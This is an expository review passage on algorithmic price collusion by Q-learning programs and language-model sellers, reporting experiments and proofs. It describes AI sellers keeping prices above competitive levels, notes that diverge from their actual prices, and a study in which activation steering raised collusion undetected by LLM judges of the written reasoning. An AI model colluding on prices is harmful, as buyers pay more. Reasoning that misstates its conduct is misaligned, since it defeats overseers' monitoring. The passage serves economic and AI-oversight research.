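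The result depended on how many prices the programs could choose from. With 25 prices instead of seven, almost no run ended in an equilibrium. The programs gradually undercut each other until one of them jumped back to a high price and the cycle began again. Average profits were still above the competitive benchmark. The jump was costly because the program that made it lost customers to the other, and within a run it was always the same program. That program had failed to learn its best response, and the other benefited, though a person who did the same might seem to be sacrificing profit for the common good.

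Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, studied two sellers that change their prices at random times, and varied how often those changes coincided, from only by chance to always. The programs colluded less when the changes coincided less often, but the size of the effect depended on what the programs could see. Programs that knew only the rival's average price since their own last change colluded only if the two sellers changed prices together most of the time, while programs that could see the rival's current price colluded almost regardless of how often the changes coincided. This fits Stigler's emphasis on detecting price cuts.

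### A proof for the prisoner's dilemma

Simulations show what programs learn to do but not why they learn it. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) proves that Q-learning can lead players from constant defection to cooperation, in a game small enough that the learning can be followed step by step.

Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The discount factor, δ, is 0.6, and each player remembers only what both did in the last round. The proof concerns a strategy called Pavlov, or "win-stay, lose-shift", in which a player cooperates if both did the same thing last round and defects otherwise. When both follow it, a player who defects once gains 1 immediately. Both then defect in the next round, which gives the first defector 2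 less than cooperation would have, and after that both cooperate again. Defecting therefore lowers a player's total discounted payoff if δ is above 0.5.

To see how the players might learn this strategy, start with a table in which defection always has the higher number:

| What both players did last round | Estimate for defecting | Estimate for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | 5 | 4 |
| Cooperated | 7 | 6 |

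Both players defect at first. Mutual defection forever is worth only 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, so each player's estimate of the value of defecting starts at 5 and falls a little every round. Once it drops below 4, the estimated value of cooperating, both players cooperate.

At first the players don't keep cooperating. After mutual cooperation, the value in the table is still 7 for defecting and 6 for cooperating, so they defect in the next round, cooperate in the one after that, and keep alternating. Alternating is worth less than 7, so the value for defecting falls towards 4.375. When it drops below 6, the players start cooperating after mutual cooperation too. From then on they cooperate in every round, and the value for cooperating rises from 6 towards 7.5, the true value of cooperating forever.

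This works only if the estimates start in the right ranges. With these payoffs, the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must start between 2.5 and 4.375. If it started at 2, the estimate for defecting would never fall below it, and the players would defect forever. The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation must start between 4.375 and 7.5, and above the estimate for defecting after mutual defection. Bertrand and colleagues call such a start "optimistic" because the initial estimates are higher than what defection can deliver.

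The example involves no exploration, meaning the players never choose at random. Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to players that sometimes explore, and show that these players reach a cooperative strategy with high probability if the exploration rate and the learning rate are both small enough. In their simulations, cooperation disappeared at an exploration rate of 0.2.

The most restrictive condition is self-play, meaning here that both players use the same table. Without exploration, they therefore switch to cooperation in the same round, so neither ever cooperates alone and gets 0. Two competing firms would normally have separate tables. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which players with separate tables still cooperate most of the time, but their proof doesn't cover that case or a market with many prices.

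### What this implies about dispositions

All these programs learn only from their own payoffs, so they give no weight to the welfare of rivals or consumers. Supracompetitive prices therefore do not require a preference for other people's welfare.

This conclusion does not depend on why the prices are high. Some critics attribute them to too little exploration, or to an update rule that revises only the estimate for the price just charged. If they are right, the programs are poor profit maximizers, but they still have no concern for each other. The objection therefore casts doubt on the claim that profit maximization is enough for collusion, but not on the claim that concern is unnecessary. The evidence that collusion in the narrower sense, with a reward-punishment strategy behind it, can also occur without concern comes from the forced-deviation results. Those are strongest in Klein's small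 market, where he checked the programs' strategies against every alternative, and weaker in the 15-price market, where researchers disagree about how much a program could gain by deviating.

The programs mostly learned how to deal with one particular rival, rather than acquiring a general inclination to cooperate. A general inclination should carry over to a new partner. When Calvano and colleagues took programs that had already learned to collude and paired them with programs from other sessions, Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. The new pairs then learned to charge high prices again in less than a tenth of the original time, though not quite as high as before. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also switched partners, but with learning turned off so that the new pairs could not relearn to collude, and a price-based version of Δ fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

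Sellers who plan ahead may not behave in the same way. A Q-learning program has no model of its rival and avoids undercutting because undercutting has turned out badly in the past. A planner might foresee retaliation and keep its price high from the first day, without hundreds of thousands of periods of practice. But it might also find the profitable departures that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated. High prices that last only because neither program has tried those departures would then collapse.

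The results are even less informative about sellers that start with habits. Calvano and colleagues started each program's table with the profits it could expect against a rival that prices at random, so the program had no history of dealing with anyone. A language model has learned from human writing before it sets its first price. It may start with a high price because shops usually do, match a competitor's price out of habit, or treat undercutting as unfair. The Q-learning experiments show that high prices can arise without any of these tendencies, but they cannot show which of them, if any, leads a language model to charge a high price.

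## Language models told only to maximize profit

Unlike a Q-learning program, a language model can set a plausible price in the first period. Fish and colleagues tested whether two such models would also arrive at supracompetitive prices when instructed to seek profit, with no mention of agreements or retaliation.

### How a language model becomes a seller

A language model keeps no memory between requests. To make it act as a seller, Fish and colleagues send it a new request in every period. The request opens with the goal, to "maximize the user's profit in the long run". It then gives the cost per unit, a price above which no customer will buy, and a table of the last 100 periods with the seller's own price, sales and profit and the rival's price. It also includes two files of notes that the model wrote in the previous period, one for plans and one for insights. The model replies with its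 observations, new versions of both files and a price.

The model can carry a plan from one period to the next only through its notes. When Fish and colleagues made GPT-4 the only seller in a market, it found the most profitable price in all 12 runs with the notes, but in only 6 of 12 when they erased both note files every period.

The request doesn't reveal the demand formula or that the rival is a program. It also doesn't mention when the market will close, so the sellers cannot reason backwards from a known last period. They cannot send each other messages. (Fish and colleagues point out that models colluded through messages in a simulated vending business that allowed them.)

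In one example, a seller's table after nine periods included these rows, with sales out of 100 potential buyers:

| Period | Own price | Rival's price | Own sales | Own profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 3.75 | 88.07 | 44.04 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 9.00 | 13.50 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 2.50 | 70.54 | 52.90 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 32.89 | 31.25 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 40.83 | 32.66 |

By period 9 both sellers charge 1.80, and this seller earns about 46 percent more than it would at the Nash price.

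### What GPT-4 charged

The main experiment used a 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Every prompt gave the model the same profit goal, followed by one of two pieces of advice. The profit wording told it to explore many strategies but not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting wording allowed risky or aggressive options and added that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

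Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets of 300 periods with each wording and averaged the results over the last 50 periods. Both wordings led to prices above the Nash price of 1.47. With the undercutting wording, the average price was 1.69 and the average profit corresponded to a Δ of about 0.55. With the profit wording, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the joint-monopoly price, and the sellers' combined profit was close to the monopoly maximum.

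When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a price below the competitor's would typically sell more, it answered yes 20 times out of 20 with either wording, so the undercutting wording gave it no new information about demand. The profit wording also doesn't make a seller better at pursuing its own profit. In markets that paired the two wordings, the seller with the profit wording charged more and earned less. The success of sellers with that wording in the main experiment depended on having a rival that was equally unlikely to undercut.

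Wording mattered even more in an auction. Two competing bidders who both value an item at $v$ should bid about $v$ and make almost no profit. Bidders earned 11.5 percent of $v$ on average when the instructions pointed out that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.6 percent when the instructions pointed out that higher bids win more often.

Fish and colleagues also tried to make the sellers less patient. In 12 runs they added a statement to the undercutting wording that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. A textbook profit maximizer might not have changed its price either, because the instruction is compatible with any discount factor δ below 1, and two such sellers can keep the joint-monopoly price in this market if δ is at least 0.39.

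In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the profit wording, and the average price was 1.79. The average profit corresponds to a Δ of 0.43, whereas two sellers that always charged 1.79 would reach about 0.89, so prices must have varied a good deal between sellers, periods or runs.

Garra tested both wordings again on DeepSeek-V3.1, with 21 runs each. Prices ended above the Nash price in 76 percent of runs with the profit wording, compared with 29 percent with the undercutting wording, for which the average price was below the Nash price. The same profit goal led to mostly supracompetitive or mostly competitive prices, depending on a sentence of advice.

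### Planting a worry in the notes

Fish and colleagues looked for an explanation in the sellers' plans. Sellers with the profit wording mentioned price wars more often than the others did, and nearly all the mentions were about avoiding one. But such mentions were rare, appearing in 239 of 88,419 sentences.

Notes can also be a poor guide to what a seller does. In the example above, the seller wrote in its period 9 notes that it should charge 25 to 50 cents less than its competitor, but in that period it went only 5 cents below the competitor's last price.

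*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against relying on what models write. It studied a small DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning before choosing a price. Adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity could move its pricing from almost competitive (Δ of 0.01) to highly collusive (Δ of 0.78). A language model that examined the written reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 percent throughout. None of the seven models tested as judges could track the change.

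Fish and colleagues tested whether expressing concern about price wars in a seller's plans affects its prices. They went back to an early period of a finished run, replaced the seller's plans with a single sentence about price wars, erased its insights and prompted it for a new price, keeping the price history the same. They used three such sentences, including one that advised against drastic price drops "to prevent a price war and potential loss in profit". Repeating this for both sellers in periods 2 to 13 of all 42 runs gave 3,024 new prices, which were on average 0.039 higher than the original prices. Four sentences about undercutting, inserted in the same way, lowered prices by 0.038.

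The notes can only show that worry and high prices occur together, and the wording of the prompt might cause both. In the planting experiment, the researchers chose the sentence, so nothing in the run could have caused both the worry and the price. Erasing the insights may have moved prices by itself, but Fish and colleagues erased them for the undercutting sentences too, so this can't explain the difference of almost 8 cents between the two sets of prices. Planting a neutral sentence would have shown how much of that difference each kind of sentence accounts for.

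The effect is small, since a planted worry moved the price by less than a tenth of the 45 cents between the Nash price and the joint-monopoly price. The experiment also measured only the next price, early in a run. It shows that a written worry can raise GPT-4's price, but not how much of the high price in an ordinary run is due to worry. The result may not carry over to other models. When Riemer and colleagues warned their DeepSeek sellers that undercutting could start a price war, the average price was 1.66, compared with 1.67 without the warning.

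The planted worries are about the seller's own lost profit and eroded margins, and none mentions harm to the rival. The experiment therefore supports the explanation that sellers keep prices high because they expect retaliation, which requires no concern for the rival.

It is less clear that the sellers had good reason to expect retaliation. Fish and colleagues estimated that when a rival's price was 10 cents lower, a seller's next price was lower by about 1 cent on average with the profit wording and about 0.2 cents with the undercutting wording. They regard this as consistent with a reward-punishment strategy, but such a mild response would hardly deter a seller from cutting its price. By the demand formula, a seller that cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.66 for one period gains 0.029 in profit. Even with the profit wording, the rival's response would cost it only about 0.013 over all later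 periods combined.

A sudden large cut might provoke a harsher response than the ordinary price movements in these data. If it would not, GPT-4 was avoiding a price war that its rival would never have started, probably because of its training text rather than experience in this market. Garra's results also fit poorly with the idea that harsher punishment kept prices high. In those runs, sellers responded more strongly to each other under the undercutting wording, yet that wording led to lower prices.

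### Letting a model write the instructions

If one sentence can move prices this much, a firm might search for the most profitable wording. Tian (2026) automated that search in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*. Two language-model sellers began with no strategic advice. After each round of simulated markets, another language model reviewed both sellers' records and notes and revised the advice given to both. Tian allowed only general advice and prohibited anything that would turn it into a secret channel between the sellers.

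The sellers were already charging supracompetitive prices before the first revision of the advice. The revisions added advice to keep a stable discount relative to the other seller and to avoid identical prices. After three rounds, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its monopoly benchmark (p = 0.03). The revised advice also worked in new markets with different demand.

However, the search made collusion steadier without significantly changing total profit. The set-up also resembles two competing firms that show their books to the same consultant and follow the same advice, so it doesn't closely model two sellers who each look after their own profit. A better test of self-interest would optimize each seller's instructions separately, using only that seller's own records.

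### Telling models not to collude

Riemer and colleagues also tested whether instructions could prevent collusion. Their sellers had no notes files and started within 5 cents of the Nash price. The table gives averages over 20 runs of 300 periods for each instruction:

| Instruction | Average price | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximize profit and collude with the competitor | 1.78 | 0.61 |
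| Maximize profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | 2.07 | 0.01 |
| Minimize the market price | 1.32 | −0.64 |
| Minimize profit | 1.28 | −1.79 |

The instruction to avoid collusion lowered Δ, but the average price rose from 1.67 to 1.90, so buyers paid more while the sellers earned less. The estimate of 1.90 is rough, with a 95 percent interval from 1.72 to 2.08, but there is no sign that the instruction lowered prices. Riemer and colleagues think the extra text made this small model worse at the task. The same instructions were more effective against collusion with GPT-5.4.

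Garra tried a milder approach and warned the DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers that the market was being monitored. With the profit wording, the average price fell from 1.73 to 1.58, but six of seven runs still ended above the Nash price. A penalty hidden from the sellers worked better, lowering the average price to 1.51. Garra reduced each seller's reported profit by more the further prices were above the Nash price and the longer they stayed there. The sellers' notes didn't clearly show that they had noticed a regulator.

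With only seven runs per condition, these numbers are uncertain, but they suggest that the sellers respond to their own profit. If they had kept prices high purely out of habit or regard for the rival, a deduction they didn't know about should have made little difference.

Asking a model whether it would collude is not much of a safeguard. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a shopkeeper to collude with other sellers, it said it would not, because collusion is illegal and unethical. A shopkeeper who relied on that answer could still end up charging supracompetitive prices.

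### Why a profit goal does not isolate self-interest

A language model's response to an instruction to maximize profit depends partly on what the model has learned from text about cooperation, price wars and competition law.

Some models visibly consider more than profit. Before the main experiment, Fish and colleagues had several models run a market alone, and Claude 2.1 abandoned two of its three runs because it was uncomfortable giving advice that might "take advantage of consumers". In the experiments by Riemer and colleagues, sellers told to minimize the market price still charged 1.32, well above their cost of 1, and even sellers told to minimize profit made a small profit on average. If models still tend to seek profit when told to minimize it, they may also keep other tendencies when told to maximize it.

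Fish and colleagues don't identify what in GPT-4's training makes it avoid price wars, because researchers can't yet trace such behavior to particular documents. They suggest that texts about antitrust, including their own paper, may teach future models to price less competitively.

The design of the pricing task matters too. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical products, where the cheaper one gets every customer. Models that chose a price every period from the raw price history, as in the design by Fish and colleagues, kept prices high. Models that saw only summaries of their own profits, and periodically chose a set of probabilities over prices, moved towards the Nash price. The designs differ in several ways, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference matters. But the result makes it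 harder to attribute the high prices to the profit goal alone.

Several control conditions would help to separate self-interest from the dispositions a model already has. The simplest is to announce that the current period is the last. A seller whose rival has been charging 1.93, and is expected to do so again, can then undercut it with no risk of retaliation. A selfish seller that understands this will cut its price, so one that stays at 1.93 has misunderstood, is following a habit or cares about its rival.

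Researchers could distinguish habit from concern for the rival's owners by varying who receives the rival's profit. In one version it would go to a family that owns the shop, and in another nobody would receive it, with the rival's prices and responses identical in both. A seller following a habit should charge the same price in both versions, while one that undercuts only when nobody receives the profit is showing concern for the owners.

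In another control, Riemer and colleagues removed the language of business by replacing price, sales and profit with X, Z and Y and asking the model to maximize Y. The average price rose to 2.83, close to the ceiling of 2.89, and Δ fell to −1.31. At that price the model earns far less than it would under competition, so the result does not show that it colludes without business language. When they explained more about how the variables were related, the average price was still 2.39, with a Δ of −0.20. The test would be more informative with a model that can find the best price on its own from the symbolic description.

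Researchers could also tell some sellers that the rival's profit is worth nothing to them and others that it counts as much as their own. If sellers told only to maximize profit charged the same prices as those told to ignore the rival's profit, there would be little reason to think an unstated concern for the rival was keeping prices up.

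## The case that learned high prices are failures of learning

Q-learning programs, unlike language models, have no habits from human writing that could explain their high prices, but poor learning might explain them. Several economists argue that the programs in many simulations neither cooperate nor scheme. Each would undercut its rival if its table held the correct value for undercutting, but its learning method keeps that value wrong. Calvano and co-authors made a similar distinction in a 2023 paper that *Learning to Charge More* cites. They call collusion *genuine* if a reward-punishment strategy sustains the high prices, and *spurious* if the programs have merely failed to find a profitable price cut.

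### Learning only from the price charged

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) distinguishes two ways a pricing program can learn, using the example of a shop that charges $7 while its rival charges $8. With *asynchronous updating*, the shop's program revises only its estimate for $7, using the profit it just made. With *synchronous updating*, the program also calculates what it would have earned at every other price, such as $6, with the rival still at $8, and revises all its estimates.

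Here, a program updates synchronously if it revises all its estimates together, and asynchronously if it revises only the cell it has just used. The terms do not describe whether the two sellers learn or change their prices at the same moment. The programs of Calvano and colleagues, for example, set their prices at the same time but update asynchronously. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos use "asynchronous" differently, to mean that sellers change prices at random times.

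*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compares the two rules in a market where the usual kind of collusion is impossible. Two sellers offer identical products that cost 2 to supply, and all buyers go to the cheaper one as long as it charges no more than 10, so the joint-monopoly price is 10. The sellers choose from 100 prices, and the Nash prices on that grid are 2.03 and 2.13. The programs have a discount factor of zero and no memory of past prices, so they cannot take future profit into account or punish a rival. Each always charges the price with the highest estimated profit. The estimates start at random between 10 and 20, which is more than any price can earn, so at first every price earns less than its estimate and the programs keep trying others.

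Asker and colleagues ran 100 simulations with each rule. They also tried a rule in between, in which a program knows only that a higher price never sells more:

| Which estimates the program revises | Lowest final price | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the price it charged (asynchronous) | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| Also others, if it can infer something from falling demand | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |
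| All prices, with exact profits (synchronous) | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |

One of the asynchronous runs shows how the sellers get stuck. From period 1,645 on, both charged 8.89 and split the buyers, so each earned about 3.45. A seller that cut its price to 8.79 would have won every buyer and earned 6.79. But its estimate of the profit at 8.79 was no higher than 3.45, because when it had tried that price earlier, it had usually sold nothing to buyers who could get a lower price from its rival. The seller could correct that estimate only by charging 8.79, which it would never do while 8.89 had the higher estimate.

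A synchronous program would soon have corrected the mistake. These programs have a learning rate of 0.1, so while the rival stays at 8.89, the estimate for 8.79 moves a tenth of the way towards 6.79 each period. If the estimate starts at 3, it rises to 3.38 after one period and 3.72 after two, and the program undercuts its rival. Asker and colleagues prove that when programs give no weight to future profits, synchronous ones can settle only at a Nash price. Asynchronous ones can settle at any price on the grid if their starting estimates vary enough.

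The middle row of the table matters because exact profits are hard to calculate. Calculating them requires the rival's price and the demand for the product, while the in-between rule requires far less information. A program that has sold nothing at a price of 8 can infer that it would have sold nothing at 9 either. Asker and colleagues point out that even a simple shopkeeper reasons this way, and they doubt that a firm would use a program that ignores such information.

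High prices also become less common as the number of competitors grows. With purely asynchronous updating, prices ended above the Nash level in every run with two sellers, 71.5 percent of runs with three, 19.9 percent with four and 0.1 percent with ten. With logit demand, high prices are more persistent, occurring in 71.9 percent of runs with four sellers.

These experiments show that poor learning alone can produce very high prices, but it is less clear that it did so in the simulations of Calvano and colleagues. Their programs made little more than Nash profit when they had no memory, whereas memoryless programs came close to monopoly in these experiments. The difference is probably due partly to how much the programs experimented at random. When Asker and colleagues added random experiments for around 9,000 periods, twice as long as the programs normally took to settle, prices fell only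 a little. But the programs of Calvano and colleagues explored for hundreds of thousands of periods.

Asker and colleagues also tested programs that remember last period's prices and value future profit. Synchronous updating considerably lowered prices here too, but they stayed above the Nash level. Asker and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to the prospect of lower profits after a price cut (as in the theory of tacit collusion) and a significant part to something other than punishment. So genuine and spurious collusion can both contribute to high prices in the same market.

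### Estimates that move together

Random experiments force a program to try prices it has written off, so they might seem to be the obvious cure. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain why a few experiments may not be enough. In their simplest pricing example, two sellers with no costs can each charge either 0.5 or 2. Buyers want 2.5 units if the lower price is 0.5 and one unit if it is 2. They buy from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices are equal. A seller's profits are:

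| | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 2** | 1 | 0 |
| **Seller charges 0.5** | 1.25 | 0.625 |

Each seller earns more by charging the low price, whatever the rival charges, but both earn more if both charge 2 than if both charge the low price. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The programs again give no weight to future profits and have no memory of past prices.

Suppose both programs are charging 2 and have an estimate of 1 for that price. Now and then one of them tries 0.5 while the other stays at 2, and earns 1.25. Each of these experiments raises its estimate for 0.5. Suppose the estimate eventually reaches 1.01 in both tables. Both programs now switch to 0.5, but because they have both cut their prices, each earns only 0.625. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate for 0.5 is

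$$0.9 \times 1.01 + 0.1 \times 0.625 \approx 0.97$$

The estimate for 2 is still 1, because neither program has charged 2 in the meantime. So both programs go back to 2, and the cycle starts again.

A program that charges 2 while its rival charges 0.5 earns nothing. In this cycle that happens only when the rival is experimenting, because the two programs otherwise change their prices together. Each program's estimate of the profit from charging 2 therefore comes mostly from periods when both charged 2, and it is too high. Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. The programs experiment independently, but their estimates move together because each one's profit depends on the other's price.

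Synchronous updating ends the cycle. In the period when both charge 0.5, each program also calculates that it would have earned nothing at 2, and lowers its estimate for 2 from 1 to 0.9. That is less than 0.97, so both stay at 0.5, and the estimate keeps falling towards zero. Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that if one action is best whatever the others do, a program that revises all its estimates at the same speed will learn it.

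The two programs would rarely switch in exactly the same period, but the argument does not require them to. If one switches first, the other sells nothing at 2, so its estimate for 2 drops and it soon switches too. Banchio and Mantegazza assume identical starting estimates in their proofs about coupling. When the starting estimates differ, the cycles become chaotic, but the programs spend a similar share of the time cooperating.

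An observer who saw only the prices would see long spells of high prices interrupted by short price wars, much as in Green and Porter's model of firms that cannot see each other's output. Banchio and Mantegazza call the pattern collusion partly for this reason. It is not collusion under the narrower definition, because these programs have no memory of past prices.

Calvano and colleagues' best reply is that programs without memory could not have responded in the next period to a forced undercut, as theirs did. Coupling alone therefore cannot explain their results, although Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed that the rival's reaction may not be punishment either.

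### Too little experimenting

Banchio and Mantegazza also calculate how much experimenting it would take to break the coupling. They use a game in which two players each have $2 and decide whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. If $g$ is 1.8, both get $3.60 when both contribute and $2 when neither does. A player who keeps the money while the other contributes gets $3.80, and the lone contributor gets $1.80. Keeping the money always pays more, but two programs that start with the same estimates can go on contributing most of the time if the share of random choices is below

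$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

For $g = 1.8$, the threshold is 67 percent. Researchers usually let programs choose at random 10 percent of the time or less. For $g = 1.2$, the threshold is 18 percent. It is lower because keeping the money gains a program $0.80 when $g = 1.2$ but $0.20 when $g = 1.8$, and programs need less experimenting to discover the larger gain.

Abada and Lambin simulated a market modelled on electricity trading, and they similarly attribute the seemingly collusive outcomes to imperfect exploration rather than to the programs' sophistication. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, summarize this line of work as showing that programs can reach high prices when something limits their ability to explore, but not when they have full computational capacity. These programs don't retain enough information about the past to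 threaten their rivals. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also consider it a weakness that such results come from programs designed to perform below their best.

That weakness matters if firms can choose their programs. A firm whose program explores too little could make it explore more, and the high prices should then disappear. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, tested this with two firms that each choose an exploration rate and then leave the decisions to memoryless Q-learning programs. A firm gains by exploring more than its rival because its program learns sooner that undercutting is profitable, and it benefits until the other program catches up. In simulations, the firms therefore tended to explore more than was best for them jointly, which weakened the collusion.

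Spurious collusion can survive even when firms choose their programs' exploration rates strategically. Conjeaud proves that in every equilibrium of this choice, both firms earn more than they would at the Nash equilibrium of the underlying game. A program that does badly out of cooperating eventually stops, so a firm that takes too much advantage of its rival's program loses the profit it made from that cooperation. This undermines one argument for ignoring spurious collusion, that it would collapse as soon as firms looked for better programs. But firms in Conjeaud's model can change only the exploration rate. A firm that could also switch to synchronous updating would have another way to find out what undercutting earns.

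More exploration also takes time, and den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel object in *Artificial Collusion* that the programs already learn too slowly to matter to a firm. If the programs in Q-learning simulations explore only briefly, their high prices may be due to incomplete learning, but exploring long enough to make that explanation unlikely may take too long for any real firm.

### Rivals that experiment at the same time

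Even a program that experiments often can draw the wrong conclusion from its results. Lambin attributes this to rivals experimenting at the same time. The logit market used by Calvano and colleagues shows how this could happen. Suppose both sellers charge the joint-monopoly price of 1.93 and each earn 0.34. A seller that tries 1.66 alone earns 0.41 and learns that undercutting raises its profit. If its rival happens to try 1.66 in the same period, each earns only 0.29, and undercutting appears to lower profit.

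The comparison with 0.34 is misleading because both prices have changed, and the program attributes the whole fall in profit to its own price change. Against a rival at 1.66, staying at 1.93 would have earned only 0.20, so the cut was the better choice. A synchronous program would correctly compare the profit from the cut with that 0.20.

Hansen, Misra and Pai studied an extreme case of coupling. As Arunachaleswaran and colleagues explain, two identical programs that make no random choices always experiment in the same way at the same time. Neither ever undercuts the other, so neither can observe what undercutting would earn. Banchio and Mantegazza describe a more surprising coupling, because their programs experiment at independent random times and still become linked through their estimates.

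Programs that experiment independently try the same price at the same time only by chance. If two programs each pick one of 15 prices at random, they pick the same one once in 15 times on average. This explanation should therefore be most plausible when competing sellers run copies of a program that uses little or no randomness.

### Prices that lock in

The programs of Banchio and Mantegazza return to the low price from time to time. *Learning to Charge More* describes how a mistake can instead become permanent. Its Q-learning programs remember last period's prices. They explore until a deadline, then always charge the price with the highest estimate in their tables. They will all charge a given high price forever if every program's table meets two conditions at the deadline.

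The first condition is that the high price has the highest estimate both after the last prices the sellers charged before the deadline and after a period in which they all charged the high price. The second is that, after such a period, no other price has an estimate above the value of charging the high price forever. For a price of 1.93 in the logit market with a discount factor of 0.95, that value is 0.337/(1 − 0.95), or 6.74. Without the second condition the lock-in could fail, because a program that keeps charging 1.93 gradually moves its estimate for that price to 6.74. If that estimate started at 8 and its estimate for undercutting was 7, the program would eventually undercut.

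Both conditions concern the program's estimates, which may be wrong. If the rival would never retaliate, charging 1.66 forever would be worth about 8.2. But a program that estimated the value of that price at 5 would never charge it after the deadline, so it would never correct the estimate.

*Learning to Charge More* also proves that programs can reach this state even when all their estimates start at zero and so favour no price. While a program explores, it chooses prices at random, favouring those with higher estimates. If every program happens to choose the high price in every period before the deadline, the estimate for that price rises, while the estimates for undercutting it stay at zero because no program has tried it. Both conditions then hold, so the probability of lock-in is at least the probability of this sequence of choices.

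The bound is positive but tiny. The calculation treats every price as equally likely in each of the first two periods, so with two sellers and 15 prices, the bound is at most $(1/15)^4$, about 1 in 50,000. Every later period before the deadline reduces it further. The bound shows that lock-in can happen but does not estimate how often. The same argument applies to the Nash price if sellers make a profit there, so luck during exploration can decide whether a market ends up competitive.

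Programs can also lock in to the high price if their random starting estimates favour it. The proof requires the learning rates in all exploration periods to add up to less than 0.25. Calvano and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.15 in their main experiment, at which two periods of exploration would exceed that limit.

These proofs therefore offer little support for the idea that the programs of Calvano and colleagues never tried undercutting. After hundreds of thousands of periods of exploration, a program has tried it many times. *Learning to Charge More* itself notes that if the program still estimates a low value for undercutting at that point, it is because it has learned that rivals punish undercutting. The lock-in result better describes programs whose owners stop them experimenting early, which firms have reason to do because random prices cost money.

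### High prices without threats or mistakes

Calvano and colleagues agree with their critics that high prices come either from threats or from a failure to optimize. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that there is a third possibility. In their model, one seller deploys its pricing program first, and a second seller then looks for the most profitable way to price against it.

The first seller's program is a *no-regret* algorithm. Over time, its average profit is at least about as high as any single price would have earned against the prices its rival actually charged. The second seller may simply draw its prices at random, with fixed probabilities. It cannot threaten the first seller, because its prices do not respond to the first seller's prices.

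A small example shows how prices can still stay high. Two sellers with no costs compete for one buyer, who pays up to 1 and buys from the cheaper seller. Each period the second seller tosses a coin and charges either 1 or 0.40. If the first seller always charges 0.39, it always makes the sale and earns 0.39. If it charges 0.99, it makes the sale only half the time but earns 0.495 on average. A no-regret program in the first seller's position therefore learns to charge 0.99. The second seller then makes the sale whenever it charges 0.40, and earns 0.20 on average. The buyer pays about 0.70 on average, although competition would push the price close to zero.

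Both sellers are doing reasonably well. The first has found the best price against the coin. The second could earn 0.98 for a while by charging 0.98 every time, but the first seller's program would then learn to charge 0.97 and the second would sell nothing.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove a much more general result. If the first seller uses any no-regret algorithm, and the second earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, both receive a constant fraction of the revenue a monopolist would make. The proofs guarantee only that prices reach a small fraction of the monopoly price, but the numerical results suggest that they reach at least 74 percent of it. The paper also shows that the two approaches can form an equilibrium. If the first seller's algorithm meets a stricter no-regret standard, the second can draw its prices at random from a fixed distribution such that neither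 seller would gain by switching strategies.

The second seller does not always undercut, because the first seller's program would lower its price too. This is much like expecting retaliation, so one could object that the example still involves a threat. But the program has no rule for punishing rivals and only adapts to the prices it has faced. Because it would learn from a long record, one forced undercut would typically change its price very little, and a test for punishment would probably find none.

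The result also depends on the two sellers setting prices differently. The high prices appear when one seller learns and the other commits to a way of pricing that takes the learning into account. In the same market with identical products, prices become competitive if both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms, a common kind that favours whichever price would have earned the most so far.

### What buyers pay, and who would have to care

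If the critics are right about the Q-learning simulations, those simulations are poor evidence of collusion in the strategic sense, but buyers would still pay the high prices. In Asker and colleagues' two-seller market, the median price was almost four times as high under asynchronous updating as under synchronous updating.

No cooperative disposition is involved either, and the sellers in that market can't foresee a price war. Their prices stay high only because of a wrong number in a table, and they charge less when given better information about their own profits. Among the human managers studied by Han, Huffman and Liu, however, those with higher cognitive skills favoured high prices. The two findings are compatible if it takes only a little skill to see that undercutting raises profits today, but more to see that it might reduce them later.

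What a regulator should do also depends on why the programs' prices are high. Stigler's theory implies that collusion becomes easier when sellers can see each other's prices. But if programs are stuck at a high price by mistake, the same information can lead them to lower it, because they can calculate what a lower price would have earned. Banchio and Mantegazza show that the designer of an online market can prevent coupling by giving the programs enough feedback for this calculation. If the programs have learned to punish price cuts, however, making rivals' prices easier to see could help them collude.

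## Training time, changing markets and evidence from real sellers

Q-learning programs need about a million periods of practice before their prices settle, whether they avoid undercutting by mistake or because they have learned that it brings retaliation. A computer can simulate that many periods quickly, but a real seller has to wait in each period for buyers to respond, and its costs, customers and rivals may change in the meantime.

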